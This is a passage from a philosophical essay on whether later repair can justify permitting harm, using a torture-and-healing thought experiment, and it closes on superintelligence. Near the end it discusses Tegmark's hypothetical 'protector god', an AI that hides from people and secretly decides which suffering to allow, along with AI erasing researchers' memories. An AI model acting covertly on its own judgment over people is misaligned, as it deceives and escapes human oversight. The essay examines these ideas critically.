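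Shiffrin thinks the cases differ because the rescuer averts a greater harm, while Wealthy provides only a pure benefit, the kind of good that Vitale later thought too weak to justify horrors. She gives harm and benefit different moral weight because, on her account, pain, disability and similar conditions set a person's experience or circumstances against their will, so that they have to endure a life they can't fully direct. Someone who merely lacks another five million dollars isn't in this position.

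Shiffrin's account measures harm by the condition someone is in, without comparing it with how she would otherwise have been. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* explain why the definition matters in practice. People tend to think that someone should be able to seek damages only if she has been harmed. The notes imagine Jimmy, who has a painful congenital condition that he could not have been born without. If harm means being worse off than one would have been, it is unclear whether anyone harmed him. Similarly, if harm means being worse off on the whole, Owen's gift might mean that nobody harmed Ruth, whom two men tortured for three days. Shiffrin's account avoids this conclusion.

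Several objections have some force. Averting a harm can be hard to distinguish from providing a benefit, since money averts harm when people are hungry and is a pure benefit only when they have enough. Parents also make children do unpleasant things for pure benefits, such as practising an instrument. Shiffrin's defender can reply that Swinburne gives parents a right over their children that Wealthy doesn't have over strangers, and that an hour of scales is a very small harm. But that second reply implies that the size of the harm matters too. If the cube had only bruised Unlucky's toe, many people would think that five million dollars more than excused it. Shiffrin's claim is therefore most plausible for serious harms.

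A more basic objection is that Wealthy may have wronged Unlucky simply because dropping heavy objects near strangers is reckless. But suppose an epidemic is killing the islanders, and he can only deliver the medicine by plane, in boxes as heavy as the gold. The risk is the same, yet he seems right to drop them, even if one breaks a man's arm. Recklessness alone therefore doesn't explain our different reactions to the two cases, which supports Shiffrin's explanation.

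Wealthy caused an injury, though, while Owen only allowed one. Suppose another islander sees the cube falling and could shout a warning. If Unlucky could then step aside and still get the gold, she obviously ought to shout. Now suppose the ground slopes, and the cube will roll into the sea unless it hits him. If she keeps quiet, he breaks his arm but becomes rich, and it is less clear that she wrongs him. Owen is like an islander who keeps quiet in the first version, because Ruth could have had the fifty years without the torture. Even in the second version, we might hesitate to let the islander decide for Unlucky, and Ruth's torture in the cellar was far worse than a broken arm.

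### The reasons behind the duty to repair

Philosophers who disagree about all this usually agree that someone who wrongs another should try to repair the loss. In *What is Tort Law For?*, John Gardner (2011) asks why. Tort law covers wrongs for which the victim can sue, such as negligence, defamation and trespass. Gardner thinks its duty of repair reflects a moral duty, which he explains with an example from Neil MacCormick.

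A father promises to take his children to the beach today. One of his students gets into serious trouble, and helping him takes all day. The father is right to break his promise, but he now has to take the children at the next good opportunity, even though he never promised to do that. Gardner explains this roughly as follows.

1. An obligation requires a particular action, such as going to the beach today. Once today has passed, nobody can perform it.
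2. The reasons behind the obligation, such as sparing the children disappointment, can be satisfied more or less fully.
3. After the breach, some of those reasons remain, and the father can still satisfy them in part.
4. If they were strong enough to require the original action, then, other things being equal, they are strong enough to require the next best one.

Gardner's *continuity thesis* implies that the reasons for paying for a loss are the same reasons the person had not to cause it. Repair is the best remaining way to respond to them.

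This makes it very odd to use the repair to justify the original failure. Owen healed Ruth because she was suffering and her life mattered. Those were also reasons to press the switch on the first day, when he could have satisfied them completely. If they were strong enough to make him spend a week healing her, it is hard to see how they were too weak to make him move his hand.

The beach example also shows that a duty to repair can follow a justified breach. As with the holiday that Beaty missed because of work, the father's absence was justified by the reason for it, not by the later trip.

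Gardner accepts that correction sometimes prevents an act from being wrong. He thinks the law of unjust enrichment works this way, since a person who receives money by mistake does wrong only if he keeps it. He criticises Goodin for treating torts the same way. On Gardner's view, compensation for a tort responds to a wrong that has already happened, and the act remains a wrong even if payment is prompt and complete.

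The two groups differ in how much harm remains after the best possible correction. A famous American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), seems to fall in the milder group. During a violent storm, a crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock, and the ship did $500 worth of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought that the crew had acted prudently but held that the shipowner had to pay. The payment helped make the crew's action fair, because a dock owner shouldn't have to pay for repairs so that someone else can keep his ship.

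This case is probably the nearest the law comes to the argument for Owen, but even here the reason for staying at the dock was to save the ship. Money could also fix the dock, so its owner had little left to complain about. In Ruth's case, the reasons for sparing her those three days remain unsatisfied even after the best healing imaginable. Gardner thinks such leftover reasons still matter after the breach because they make regret and remorse appropriate, and Owen feels neither.

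Gardner makes a related point about torture. Corrective justice is about moving gains and losses back between two people after a transaction. But if the secret police torture a woman, her main complaint is that they tortured anyone at all, not that they gave her something that belonged to someone else. There is enough freedom from torture for everyone.

Critics of the continuity thesis, including John Goldberg, Benjamin Zipursky and Victor Tadros, say that it neglects how the wrongdoing itself helps create the duty to repair. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends Gardner against them. Owen's position would be worse if the critics were right. He would owe Ruth repair because he had wronged her, so anyone who used the repair to justify what he did would be denying the wrong that made it due.

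### Failing to prevent harm, in law

Most of the law of compensation deals with people who cause harm. English and American common law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, so Owen might have broken no legal duty to Ruth. Germany and France make it a crime not to help someone in danger when one safely could. The offence is complete once the person fails to help, so a court could still convict someone who healed the victim afterwards, though it might give him a lighter sentence.

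States have wider duties to prevent harm than strangers do. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out what follows when a state breaches its duties. Under Article 29, a state that breaches an obligation must still perform it. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, the state remains bound even if it stops the wrongful conduct and makes full reparation. Article 30 separately requires a state to stop a continuing breach. According to the UN commentary on that article, this protects the international community's interest in the rule of law as well as the injured state.

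The rule has limits. If one state seriously breaches a treaty with another, the injured state may choose to end the treaty, and the duty may end with it. The state that broke the treaty can't end either by paying. A breach of general international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, never ends the underlying obligation.

Article 29 mostly concerns future conduct. Applied to Owen, it would mean that healing Ruth in the second week doesn't entitle him to leave her in the cellar if the men come back. Another part of the articles lists circumstances that can stop the original breach from being wrongful, such as valid consent, self-defence and necessity. Later payment is not on the list. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to compensate for the damage, like the shipowner in Minnesota. The Commission also distinguishes consent given beforehand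 from acceptance afterwards, which can only end the injured state's right to complain.

The International Court of Justice applied a duty to prevent genocide in the case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide, but it found that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent it, according to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). The Court relied on the strong political, military and financial links that gave Belgrade influence over the Bosnian Serbs (UN News, 2007).

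The Court treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of conduct. Once a state learns of a serious risk, it must use the means reasonably available to it, and showing that those means would probably have failed is no excuse. But the Court awarded no compensation. UN News quotes its explanation that nobody had shown that Serbia would have averted the genocide if it had tried. The Court treated its declaration that Serbia had broken the law as the appropriate satisfaction, and ordered Serbia to take steps to comply with the Genocide Convention. Its findings, reproduced in JURIST's *ICJ* (2007), include Serbia's failure to hand over Ratko Mladic, the general indicted for the genocide, to the tribunal in The Hague.

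In an article summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, the lawyer Andrea Gattini criticises the Court's refusal to award money. He thinks its reasoning was contradictory and that it should have found a way to compensate the victims' heirs. Bosnia, however, had not explicitly asked for money for this breach. Serbia's failure was a breach whether or not it owed anyone money. We can't tell from the judgment what the Court would have said to a state that had let a genocide happen and then compensated the survivors lavishly, but nothing in the Court's account of the breach depends on what a state does afterwards.

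Serbia had influence over the killers but didn't have to pay compensation because the Court wasn't certain that Serbia could have stopped them. Owen could certainly have stopped the torture, so under the Court's reasoning he would have breached the duty and also owed compensation.

### Refusing the money

Some victims have refused compensation because they feared that accepting it would seem to settle the matter. The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo began demonstrating in Buenos Aires in 1977, demanding to know what had happened to the children Argentina's military dictatorship had seized. The movement split in 1986 over leadership, strategy and how to deal with the new civilian government. A 1994 law offered the families of the disappeared more than $200,000 each, paid in government bonds. The Association of Mothers, led by Hebe de Bonafini, rejected the payments as blood money. The other group,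 the Founding Line, left the decision to each family.

The timing helps explain the anger. By 1994, laws limiting prosecutions and presidential pardons had freed most of the officers responsible, and many families still didn't know where the bodies were. To families who refused the money, accepting it looked like agreeing to stop asking where they were. Families who accepted could see the payment as the state's admission of what it had done, and they could go on demanding trials.

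Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* distinguishes apologetic compensation, which expresses regret through money, goods or services, from non-apologetic compensation, which makes up for a loss without expressing regret. According to Hayenhjelm, the dominant view is that compensation can't fully repair a moral wrong unless punishment or apology comes with it. The same cheque could be either kind of compensation, and the Mothers disagreed partly about which kind they were getting. Both groups thought the disappearances were crimes, and neither took the money as a reason to think otherwise.

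Owen's gift is not an apology, since he believes he did nothing wrong. Ruth accepted it without knowing about the switch. If she finds out, she might reasonably want to give back whatever she can, but she can't return her health or the years she has already lived.

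## What later repair can and cannot undo

Ruth can't return what Owen gave her, and Owen can't return her to the morning before the men took her. How much of a harm he can undo depends on what kind of harm it is, since an ordinary surgeon can mend a broken wrist but nobody can yet bring back the dead. To keep track of what each repair achieves, we can split the harm H from the earlier comparison of gifts into two parts:

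H = S + A

S is the suffering during the three days, and A is everything bad that comes after them, such as injuries, nightmares and lost work. Owen's healing can reduce A, perhaps to zero, but it can't reduce S, because that suffering was over before he went into the cellar.

Healing therefore makes some difference to whether permitting the torture can be justified. Suppose S is 70 of the torture's 100 points and A is 30. If some further good really depended on the torture, it would have to be worth more than 100 to justify a bystander who can't heal, but only more than 70 to justify one who heals perfectly. Likewise, a surgeon who can close wounds well may cut where a clumsier one should not. But Owen would still need a good worth more than 70, however skilled his healing in the second week.

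### Body and mind

Injuries to the body are usually the easiest to repair, because people mostly need their bodies for what they can do with them. If Owen regrows Ruth's broken teeth, she can eat and smile as before, and she has little reason to mind that they aren't the originals. But the repair doesn't undo the pain she felt when she lost them. In Greek myth, an eagle ate Prometheus's liver every day, and the punishment could continue because the liver grew back completely every night.

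The mind is harder to repair. Many survivors of torture develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a terrible event keep intruding, often with nightmares and constant alertness. According to *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD*, most therapies that focus on the trauma reduce fear but leave the original memory intact, so the fear can return. Some researchers have tried to change the memory itself. They think recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, until the brain stores it again, and that a drug might weaken it then.

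The drug researchers have studied most is propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and related hormones. *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (Brunet, 2018) describes a trial of sixty adults with long-standing PTSD. Once a week for six weeks, they took either propranolol or a placebo, then briefly recalled their trauma ninety minutes later. On a clinician-scored scale, the propranolol group ended up 11.5 points better than the placebo group. However, NEJM Journal Watch noted that only fifteen patients in each group completed the full protocol.

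Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues, a French team, repeated the procedure with sixty-six adults and found no difference between propranolol and a placebo at the end of treatment (*Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*, 2021). Symptoms fell by 39 percent with propranolol and 34 percent with the placebo, and about six in ten patients in each group no longer had PTSD a week later. The two trials differed mainly in how much the placebo patients improved. Roullet and colleagues suggest that recalling the event in a safe hospital with sympathetic staff may have helped everyone.

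Many of the same researchers also asked whether the drug changed what remembering was like. Taïb, Birmes and colleagues (2025), in *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations*, gave forty-six patients nineteen questions about their memory of the event, before and after treatment. The answers didn't differ between the propranolol and placebo groups. In both groups, patients whose symptoms improved also tended to find the memory less intense and to feel less as if they were back in the past.

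Pooling the trials gives a more hopeful but not very secure result. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined seven trials with 251 participants and estimated a relative risk of 0.65 in favour of propranolol, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.93. This estimate combines trials that treated old trauma with trials that gave the drug within hours or days of an injury to prevent PTSD. An earlier review, *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, found that controlled studies of this early use had failed to show a benefit. After the November 2015 attacks in Paris, French hospitals compared reconsolidation-based treatment with usual care in 332 adults. According to *Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment* (2025), this was a preference trial, in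 which patients' wishes help decide their treatment, so any difference between the groups may partly reflect which patients wanted each treatment.

The best recent result comes from *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of ninety-nine British health workers who had unwanted images of traumatic events at work, such as patients' deaths. One group briefly brought an image to mind and then played Tetris for twenty minutes, rotating the blocks in their heads. The game is meant to compete with the image for the same visual abilities. A second group listened to Mozart, and a third had only their usual care. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 in the Tetris group and 5 in each of the others, and the difference lasted for twenty-four weeks. Only twenty-six of the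 forty people in the Tetris group gave data for the fourth week, compared with fifty of the other fifty-nine, so the true effect may be smaller.

The trial counted images that came back involuntarily. It didn't aim to make the nurses forget the deaths, or test whether they could still recall them deliberately. Current treatments can make such memories much less distressing, but they fall far short of Owen's complete cure, and nobody has shown that they can erase the memory of a particular event.

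### If Ruth forgot everything

If Owen could erase the three days from Ruth's memory, his defender might say that the torture no longer matters to her. A 1984 case from Derek Parfit seems to support this. A patient needs a safe but very painful operation, and he can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, the hospital gives patients a drug that makes them forget the operation. He wakes up not knowing whether he has had his. The nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later. Many people in his place would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because then the pain would be over.

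But the patient is only hoping for good news, and it's too late for him to choose. If the hospital had asked him a week earlier which operation to book, he would have asked for the shorter one. A friend who booked the ten-hour operation for him because he would wake up relieved would have done him a disservice. Owen decided on the first day, when all the pain still lay ahead, so he was in the same position as the person booking the operation.

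People's hopes may also vary more than the case suggests. *Why are people so darn past biased?* reports far more people with a bias towards the past than earlier work had led its authors to expect, and questions how far we can generalise from Parfit's patient.

Midazolam, a common sedative, usually calms patients during an unpleasant procedure and often leaves them remembering little of it. Suppose instead that a hospital could stock either an anaesthetic or a pill that costs the same but only makes patients forget the pain. If forgotten pain didn't count, it wouldn't matter which one the hospital chose. But people would not accept a hospital choosing the pill, even though its patients would never complain.

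Forgetting may not even remove the after-effects. *From Bench to Bedside*, a review of anaesthetics and PTSD, reports that most studies of propofol suggest it makes PTSD more likely. But a randomised trial of patients on ventilators found the same rate of PTSD whether or not doctors sedated them with propofol and midazolam. In studies where doctors choose who gets a drug, the patients who receive it may also have been in a worse state to begin with.

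A person can be wronged without knowing it, even at the time. Page (2023), in *Presentism, Timelessness, and Evil*, points out that someone could do evil things to him under a general anaesthetic and he might never find out. Erasing Ruth's memory could itself wrong her in this way. Without the memory, she can't testify against the two men, decide whether to forgive them, or keep away from Owen. She might still want to forget, and that would be a good reason to help her. But her choice would mean little unless she knew what she was giving up, so Owen would first have to tell her about the switch.

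### Lost years

Ruth lost three days, but some victims lose decades. A woman might go to prison at twenty-five for a crime she didn't commit and come out at fifty-five. A doctor with Owen's powers could make her body twenty-five again, which would give her back as many years as she lost. This would be worth far more than any sum a court could award.

The years she got back would still be different from the ones she lost. If she had a baby daughter when she went to prison, the daughter is now thirty. The doctor could make the daughter an infant again only by erasing the adult she has become, which would take thirty years from her to compensate her mother. Much of what people lose in prison is time with others whose lives carry on without them, and repairing one person can't return it. The longer the imprisonment, the larger this share of the loss.

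### The dead

Now suppose the men had killed Ruth on the third day. Owen has a complete scan of her body and brain from the week before, and he builds a living woman from it. She has Ruth's face, her jokes and her memories up to the scan. She thanks him, lives fifty happy years and calls her life wonderful.

Whether this repairs anything for Ruth depends on whether the woman is Ruth. On one view, a person survives as long as someone continues her memories and character in the right way, and a good enough copy does this. On another, a person is a living body, and Ruth died when her body did. Hill relied on a similarly strict view in his theodicy when he said that someone exactly like Ruth, but with a different origin, would be only a duplicate of her. Many religious believers think a soul carries a person's identity through death, which would give God a way to restore the dead that Owen doesn't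 have.

Owen could have built the copy of Ruth on the second day, while Ruth was still alive in the cellar. Nobody would have told Ruth that things were going well for her because a woman with her memories was having lunch in the sun. If that lunch did Ruth no good while she was alive, it's hard to see how it could do her good once the men had killed her. Benefiting someone else doesn't compensate the victim, even if that person has the victim's name and tastes.

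Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose, and that having a copy continue your mental life could be about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, Owen's restored woman gives Ruth most of what she would want from survival. But the woman's memories stop at the scan, so she is in the same position as the Ruth who had forgotten everything, and the three days still happened.

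Owen can't be sure which view is correct, and this affects what he may risk. Let *p* be the chance that the restored woman is Ruth. If he prevents the killing and gives her the good years, Ruth gets G. If he permits it, she can expect *p* × G − H. The difference is

(1 − *p*) × G + H.

When Ruth was certain to receive the gift, its size didn't affect the comparison. Here a larger gift makes permission worse, because Ruth may lose all of it. With a gift of 1000, a harm of 100 and a 90 percent chance that the copy is Ruth, her expected loss from permission is 200 instead of 100. Pressing the switch wouldn't have required Owen to be right about personal identity.

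### Whether the past still exists

All these repairs begin after the harm and affect only what follows it. Some philosophers have hoped to address the past itself, most simply by denying that it exists. *Presentism* is the view that only present things exist. Craig and several other Christian philosophers have argued that if presentism is true, no evil will exist in the perfected world to come. They describe evil as vanquished or defeated, which Page takes to require that it no longer exists, though defeat in Adams's sense doesn't require this.

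Presentism doesn't make repair count in Owen's favor. His defender might say that by the second week there was no torture left to hold against him, but that would be equally true if Owen had gone home and left Ruth in agony, because the three days would have stopped existing at the same moment. Presentism also couldn't have excused Owen on the first day, when the torture was present.

Page raises the further problem that something has to make it true that Ruth's torture happened. A presentist can say that the world now has the property of having contained it. But Samuel Lebens and Tyron Goldschmidt have argued that, on this account, the past torture is bad because it's bad for the present world to have that property. This is an odd explanation of why torture was bad, and it means that something bad remains. Francesco Orilia replies that only the original event contained real suffering. He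 seems right that a property can't hurt anyone, but Page's example of the anaesthetic shows that something can be evil without hurting.

Some presentists deny that truths about the past need anything in the present to make them true. Page thinks believers in a God who exists in time would still face a difficulty, since a perfect God forgets nothing and most of these believers think he can feel sorrow. He compares such a God to a father whose daughter has died terribly. Even if her death led to laws that saved others, Page thinks the father would be right to feel anguish for her. God would then feel some anguish in the perfected world, so some evil would remain. Page concludes that presentism removes evil completely only if combined with several controversial beliefs, such as that nothing his creatures do can make God suffer.

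Lebens and Goldschmidt make the bolder proposal that God could remove evils from the past. This seems to need a second kind of time, in which history itself can change, so that history includes Ruth's torture at one stage but not at a later one. Even if this is possible, Ruth still suffered at the earlier stage, and Owen still stood by.

### Rescue by copying

Alexey Turchin, who writes about the long-term risks of advanced technology, has proposed a way for a future superintelligence to reach people who suffered in the past, or who are suffering somewhere beyond its reach. He works with *observer-moments*, single moments of someone's experience, and makes four assumptions:

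- Everything that is possible exists somewhere.
- Superintelligence is possible.
- Whether a later moment belongs to the same person depends only on how similar the moments are, and not on any continuous stream of consciousness.
- Cruel superintelligences are rare, and benevolent ones have vastly more computing power between them.

Applied to Ruth, the method would work as follows.

1. The superintelligence works out what Ruth's experience was like at noon on the second day and creates a thousand copies of that moment.
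2. There are now 1001 moments that feel exactly the same from the inside. Someone having this experience should reason as if she were equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that she is with the superintelligence is 1000/1001, or about 99.9 percent.
3. For each copy, the superintelligence creates next moments in which the pain fades, followed by a long and happy life.
4. It does the same for later moments in the cellar.

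Even one copy at each step would eventually be enough. The chance of still being in the original series would halve with each step, falling to 1 in 1024 after ten. Turchin thinks the method could help everyone who has ever suffered, including animals, though he doesn't claim it's the best one.

The obvious drawback is that the superintelligence has to create a thousand moments of agony to rescue one. Turchin first answered that very short pains should count for little, since people can bear a tenth of a second of almost anything. A critic told him that something has gone badly wrong if a plan to prevent suffering involves simulating so much of it. Turchin has since suggested versions that he thinks add no moments of suffering.

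A deeper problem is that the original series continues in one of the 1001 women, who experiences the cellar until the men leave on the third day. The other thousand don't shorten her time there. The copying changes what she should expect without changing what happens to her. Turchin would say that under his third assumption no single future is hers, since all of them follow equally well from her present moment. But then the rest of the torture is also one of her futures. If his assumption is false, as it would be if Ruth were a particular living body, the happy futures belong to other people.

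If copying can move Ruth out of a cellar, as the argument assumes, a cruel superintelligence could also use it to move happy people into one. Turchin recognizes this and relies on benevolent superintelligences having enough computing power to get people back.

### What stays after every repair

Later repair does not change the fact that Ruth suffered or the fact that Owen let her suffer. These facts are separate, since a person can suffer without anyone allowing it, but they are easy to confuse here because both are true in Ruth's case. For example, two patients might wake during surgery and feel everything for ten minutes. The first patient's anaesthetic failed without warning, and the anaesthetist corrected it as fast as anyone could have. The second patient's anaesthetist saw the dial and knew what it meant, but did nothing because he was curious to see what would happen. Both anaesthetists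 later send flowers, and both patients forget the pain and recover fully.

The two patients had the same ten minutes of pain, which no treatment can undo. But only the second patient has a complaint about his anaesthetist's decision. Repairing his body or memory can't answer that complaint, because the decision was not an injury to either.

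## Whether a superintelligence able to repair harms may permit them

A machine that could heal people as Owen does would often be in the position of the anaesthetist who saw the dial. It would notice harms as they began and have to decide whether to stop them, knowing that it could repair much of the damage. Writers on AI have mainly discussed how far such a machine should interfere in people's lives. They seem to have said much less about whether its ability to heal would change the answer, so most conclusions on that point are inferences from the arguments about Ruth and Owen.

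### A protector that hides

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a superintelligence that he calls a *protector god*. It can do almost anything and tries to make people as happy as possible, but it acts only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own lives, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. If it had existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke, and it could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone would attribute to luck.

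Tegmark's protector god lets some preventable suffering happen because stopping all of it would make its existence too obvious. Tegmark counts this as a drawback. He compares the protector god to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who knew about German submarine attacks but acted on only some of the warnings to protect their secret. He also draws a comparison with theodicy. Some religious scholars say that God permits suffering to leave people some freedom, while the protector god permits it because people are happier overall if they *feel* free.

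The codebreakers hid because an enemy would have used the discovery against them. The protector god has no such enemy, and its hiding benefits everyone except the victims it leaves unprotected. Maitzen would say that it treats them as God treated Jack, whose pain served other people. Keeping the secret also doesn't seem to require leaving Ruth in the cellar, since a machine that can give Hitler a stroke can make a lock fail. But if no lock ever held a kidnap victim, someone would eventually notice, so the machine would have to ration its rescues. Hiding would limit its repairs too, because a woman who recovered completely from torture in a week would attract more attention than a broken lock.

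Another of Tegmark's machines, the *Gatekeeper*, has the single goal of preventing anyone from building a second superintelligence. It might secretly erase researchers' memories of their progress, but it would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or even going extinct. It would have Owen's knowledge and power without caring about Ruth at all. Unlike with God or Owen, people would have chosen its goal in advance, so Ruth could reasonably complain to its builders.

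### Domination and rescue

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to living under any superintelligence, however kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices without having to answer to his interests as he sees them. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. Citizens of a well-run state are not in the pet's position, because they can contest the state's decisions and ultimately overthrow it. Since nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, Sparrow thinks that people who care about freedom have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to one.

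Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist, because God could also interfere without anyone's permission and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least without qualification. He imagines a future in which luxury has so corrupted people that they plan to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let them, and Luck thinks one that could step in would be better. He thinks people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as they can be while something may still interfere when that is the right thing to do.

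Luck thinks that preventing an unjust harm is sometimes wrong, because interference restricts freedom. It would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who punishes a child by burning him with a cigarette.

He doesn't discuss repair, but his example is a good test of it. The superintelligence might be able to heal the burn completely by bedtime and take away the child's fear. If it had to weigh the harm against the parent's freedom, healing would make the harm count for less, and at some point the parent's freedom might outweigh it. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, most likely because the freedom to burn a child has no weight, as Pereboom said about the freedom of evildoers in general. Parents do need some freedom to scold badly, so that freedom has some weight.

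Standing back would not answer Sparrow's complaint either. Ruth would be no freer in a cellar that a machine had decided not to open, because she would have no control over its decision. If domination is the worry, it would help more to give people some say over when the machine acts, for example by having it come when someone calls, as Ruth would have done in the first minute. Sparrow could still object that the machine would be able to ignore her call.

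### Where the comparison with God breaks down

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, compares a superintelligence to God attribute by attribute, matching God's unlimited power with enormous computing ability and God's knowledge of everything with access to vast amounts of data. But he thinks a superintelligence would not inherently have moral authority, and he worries that people will treat it as though it did. They may come to trust it as automatically as they trust a calculator's multiplication. In one of his examples, a machine that has prevented a dozen wars announces that a hundred people must be killed for the good of future generations, and he asks what the public would think.

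If a superintelligence let a hundred people be tortured and said that its reasons were too complicated to explain, many people might excuse it, trusting that the reasons were good. Sceptical theists reason this way about God, but they already believe, on other grounds, that God is perfectly good. People would have only the superintelligence's past record as a reason to trust it.

Four differences between God and a superintelligence matter for the argument from repair.

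| | God, as most theodicies describe him | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreknowledge | Knows the future, or everything about it that anyone could know | Forecasts from data and sometimes gets it wrong |
| Certainty of repair | Can guarantee it | Might break down or change its goals first |
| A creator's rights | Gave people their existence | Owes its own existence to people |
| Afterlife | Can give one that never ends | Could at most build something similar |

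A superintelligence with limited foreknowledge has an excuse that God doesn't have. Before the men took Ruth, it might not have known what they were going to do. But it also couldn't have been sure that she would recover or one day accept what had happened. Once the torture had started, the excuse would no longer apply, because it would not need to predict the harm to know about it.

The machine's uncertain future weakens its promises. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that it will fail or change its goals, the chance that it will still be keeping a promise after fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. Pruss's principle excuses an agent who *will* compensate the victim many times over, but this machine could not guarantee fifty years of compensation.

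A superintelligence that had fed and cared for someone since birth might claim the right Swinburne gives to benefactors, with the same restrictions. But it could claim to be a creator only of beings it had made, such as people in a simulated world.

The blogger who writes as Philosophy Bear imagines a simulated person complaining to the simulator who runs her world. The simulator asks whether she would prefer never to have existed. When she says no, the simulator explains that the project has a limited computing budget, that it would lose its funding if it produced only blissful lives, and that every life in it is worth living, with an afterlife if necessary. Philosophy Bear thinks this defence is adequate on at least one coherent view of ethics. But it mostly defends creating her. It doesn't show that the simulator may watch while someone tortures her, just as giving animals lives worth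 living doesn't entitle a farmer to be cruel to them.

The last difference matters most when victims die. On traditional beliefs, God can still be good to them after death, but a copy that a machine built from a scan might not be the person who died. The machine's future is also limited, so its permitting harm can't be defended by appealing to goods that last for ever.

### Harms the machine could have stopped

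People might look to a superintelligence to repair three kinds of harm: harms it could have stopped, harms that happened before it could stop anything, and harms that people accept now because they expect a future machine to repair them. Only the first kind would put it in Owen's position.

Some people will be willing to weigh these harms. Suppose a harm counts as 100, the machine has a 90 percent chance of being able to repair it, and a successful repair undoes 80 percent of it. The expected unrepaired harm is

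100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 28.

By this calculation, a good that depended on the machine not intervening would have to be worth more than 28, rather than more than 100, to justify its inaction.

It is easy to put too much into the 80 percent. Extra gifts don't belong there, because the machine could have given them anyway, and no repair can remove suffering that is already over. If 70 of the 100 points are the suffering itself, as in the earlier figures for Ruth, even a perfect cure undoes only 30 percent of the harm. The expected remainder is then

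100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 73.

Suppose a superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of repairing 80 percent of a harm scored at 100 points. The expected remaining harm is 28 points. That figure might fit a broken leg that the machine sets within minutes, because most of the harm would have come later, but it doesn't fit three days of torture, where the suffering comes before the repair. The figure is also an average, since out of ten people, about nine would be left with 20 points of harm and one with the full 100. The machine would also have to estimate its own abilities. If it overrated them, and the true figures were 70 percent and 50 percent, the expected remaining harm would be 65 points.

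Other people think this method is wrong for horrors even if the figures are accurate, partly because tiny benefits to enough people will always outweigh a horror. Suppose the protector god lets one horror happen so that everyone can go on feeling free, and eight billion people each gain a hundred-millionth of a point from the feeling. Their total gain of 80 outweighs Ruth's 73, although none of them would notice their own share. The figures also leave out who is responsible, so they can't represent Ruth's complaint that the machine is leaving her in the cellar. And it isn't clear what it would mean for 28 percent of a horror to remain.

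People who refuse to weigh horrors face a difficulty, because towns permit driving although some drivers will cause horrors, and a machine that removed every such risk would have to forbid most of what people do. A distinction from Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist (someone who hopes that technology will take people far beyond their present limits), may help. In *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?*, Cannon (2012) says he trusts that a compassionate "posthumanity" created our world. He thinks that nothing justifies any specific evil, but that the *risk* of evil may be justified, because opportunities for good can't exist without that risk. In his view, a creator who wants to produce more compassionate creators, rather than just extensions of itself, has to let go of them gradually, as parents do with a growing child. He thinks the same opportunity justifies having children or building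 artificial general intelligence.

Cannon's defence doesn't rely on later repair, and his distinction between risks and specific evils counts against Owen. There was a risk when the men first thought of kidnapping someone. By the first night in the cellar there was a specific evil, and Cannon thinks specific evils have no justification. He could reply that a creator who stopped every specific evil would leave no risk, but parents can give a teenager real independence and still pull her out of a river.

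### When standing back is right

A superintelligence would still have good reasons not to prevent everything. People recover on their own from many harms, such as a scraped knee or money lost on a foolish bet, and often learn from them. Reliable healing would make it easier to leave such harms alone, because some injuries that used to be permanent would last only a few days.

People can also agree to risks in advance. A climber might ask the machine to catch her only if a fall would kill her, and to mend any broken bones afterwards. She could not then complain if it let her break her wrist. A machine that could talk to everyone could usually ask for consent instead of guessing, though it would have to let people change their minds. Philosophy Bear suggests that we might have agreed to live in a world with evil before we entered it, but admits that it would be unclear in what sense the person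 who agreed was us. Even if it was us, we could not withdraw an agreement we had forgotten.

The best argument for waiting is probably that prevention relies on forecasts, while repair responds to injuries that have already happened. Suppose one meeting between strangers in ten thousand would lead to an assault, and the machine's forecasts are right 99 percent of the time, whether or not an assault is coming. In a million meetings there would be 100 assaults, and the machine would foresee 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms from the harmless meetings. Tegmark describes a novel by Marshall Brain, *Manna*, in which computers can temporarily disable people's control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. With these figures, about 99 of every 100 people the computers paralysed would be innocent.

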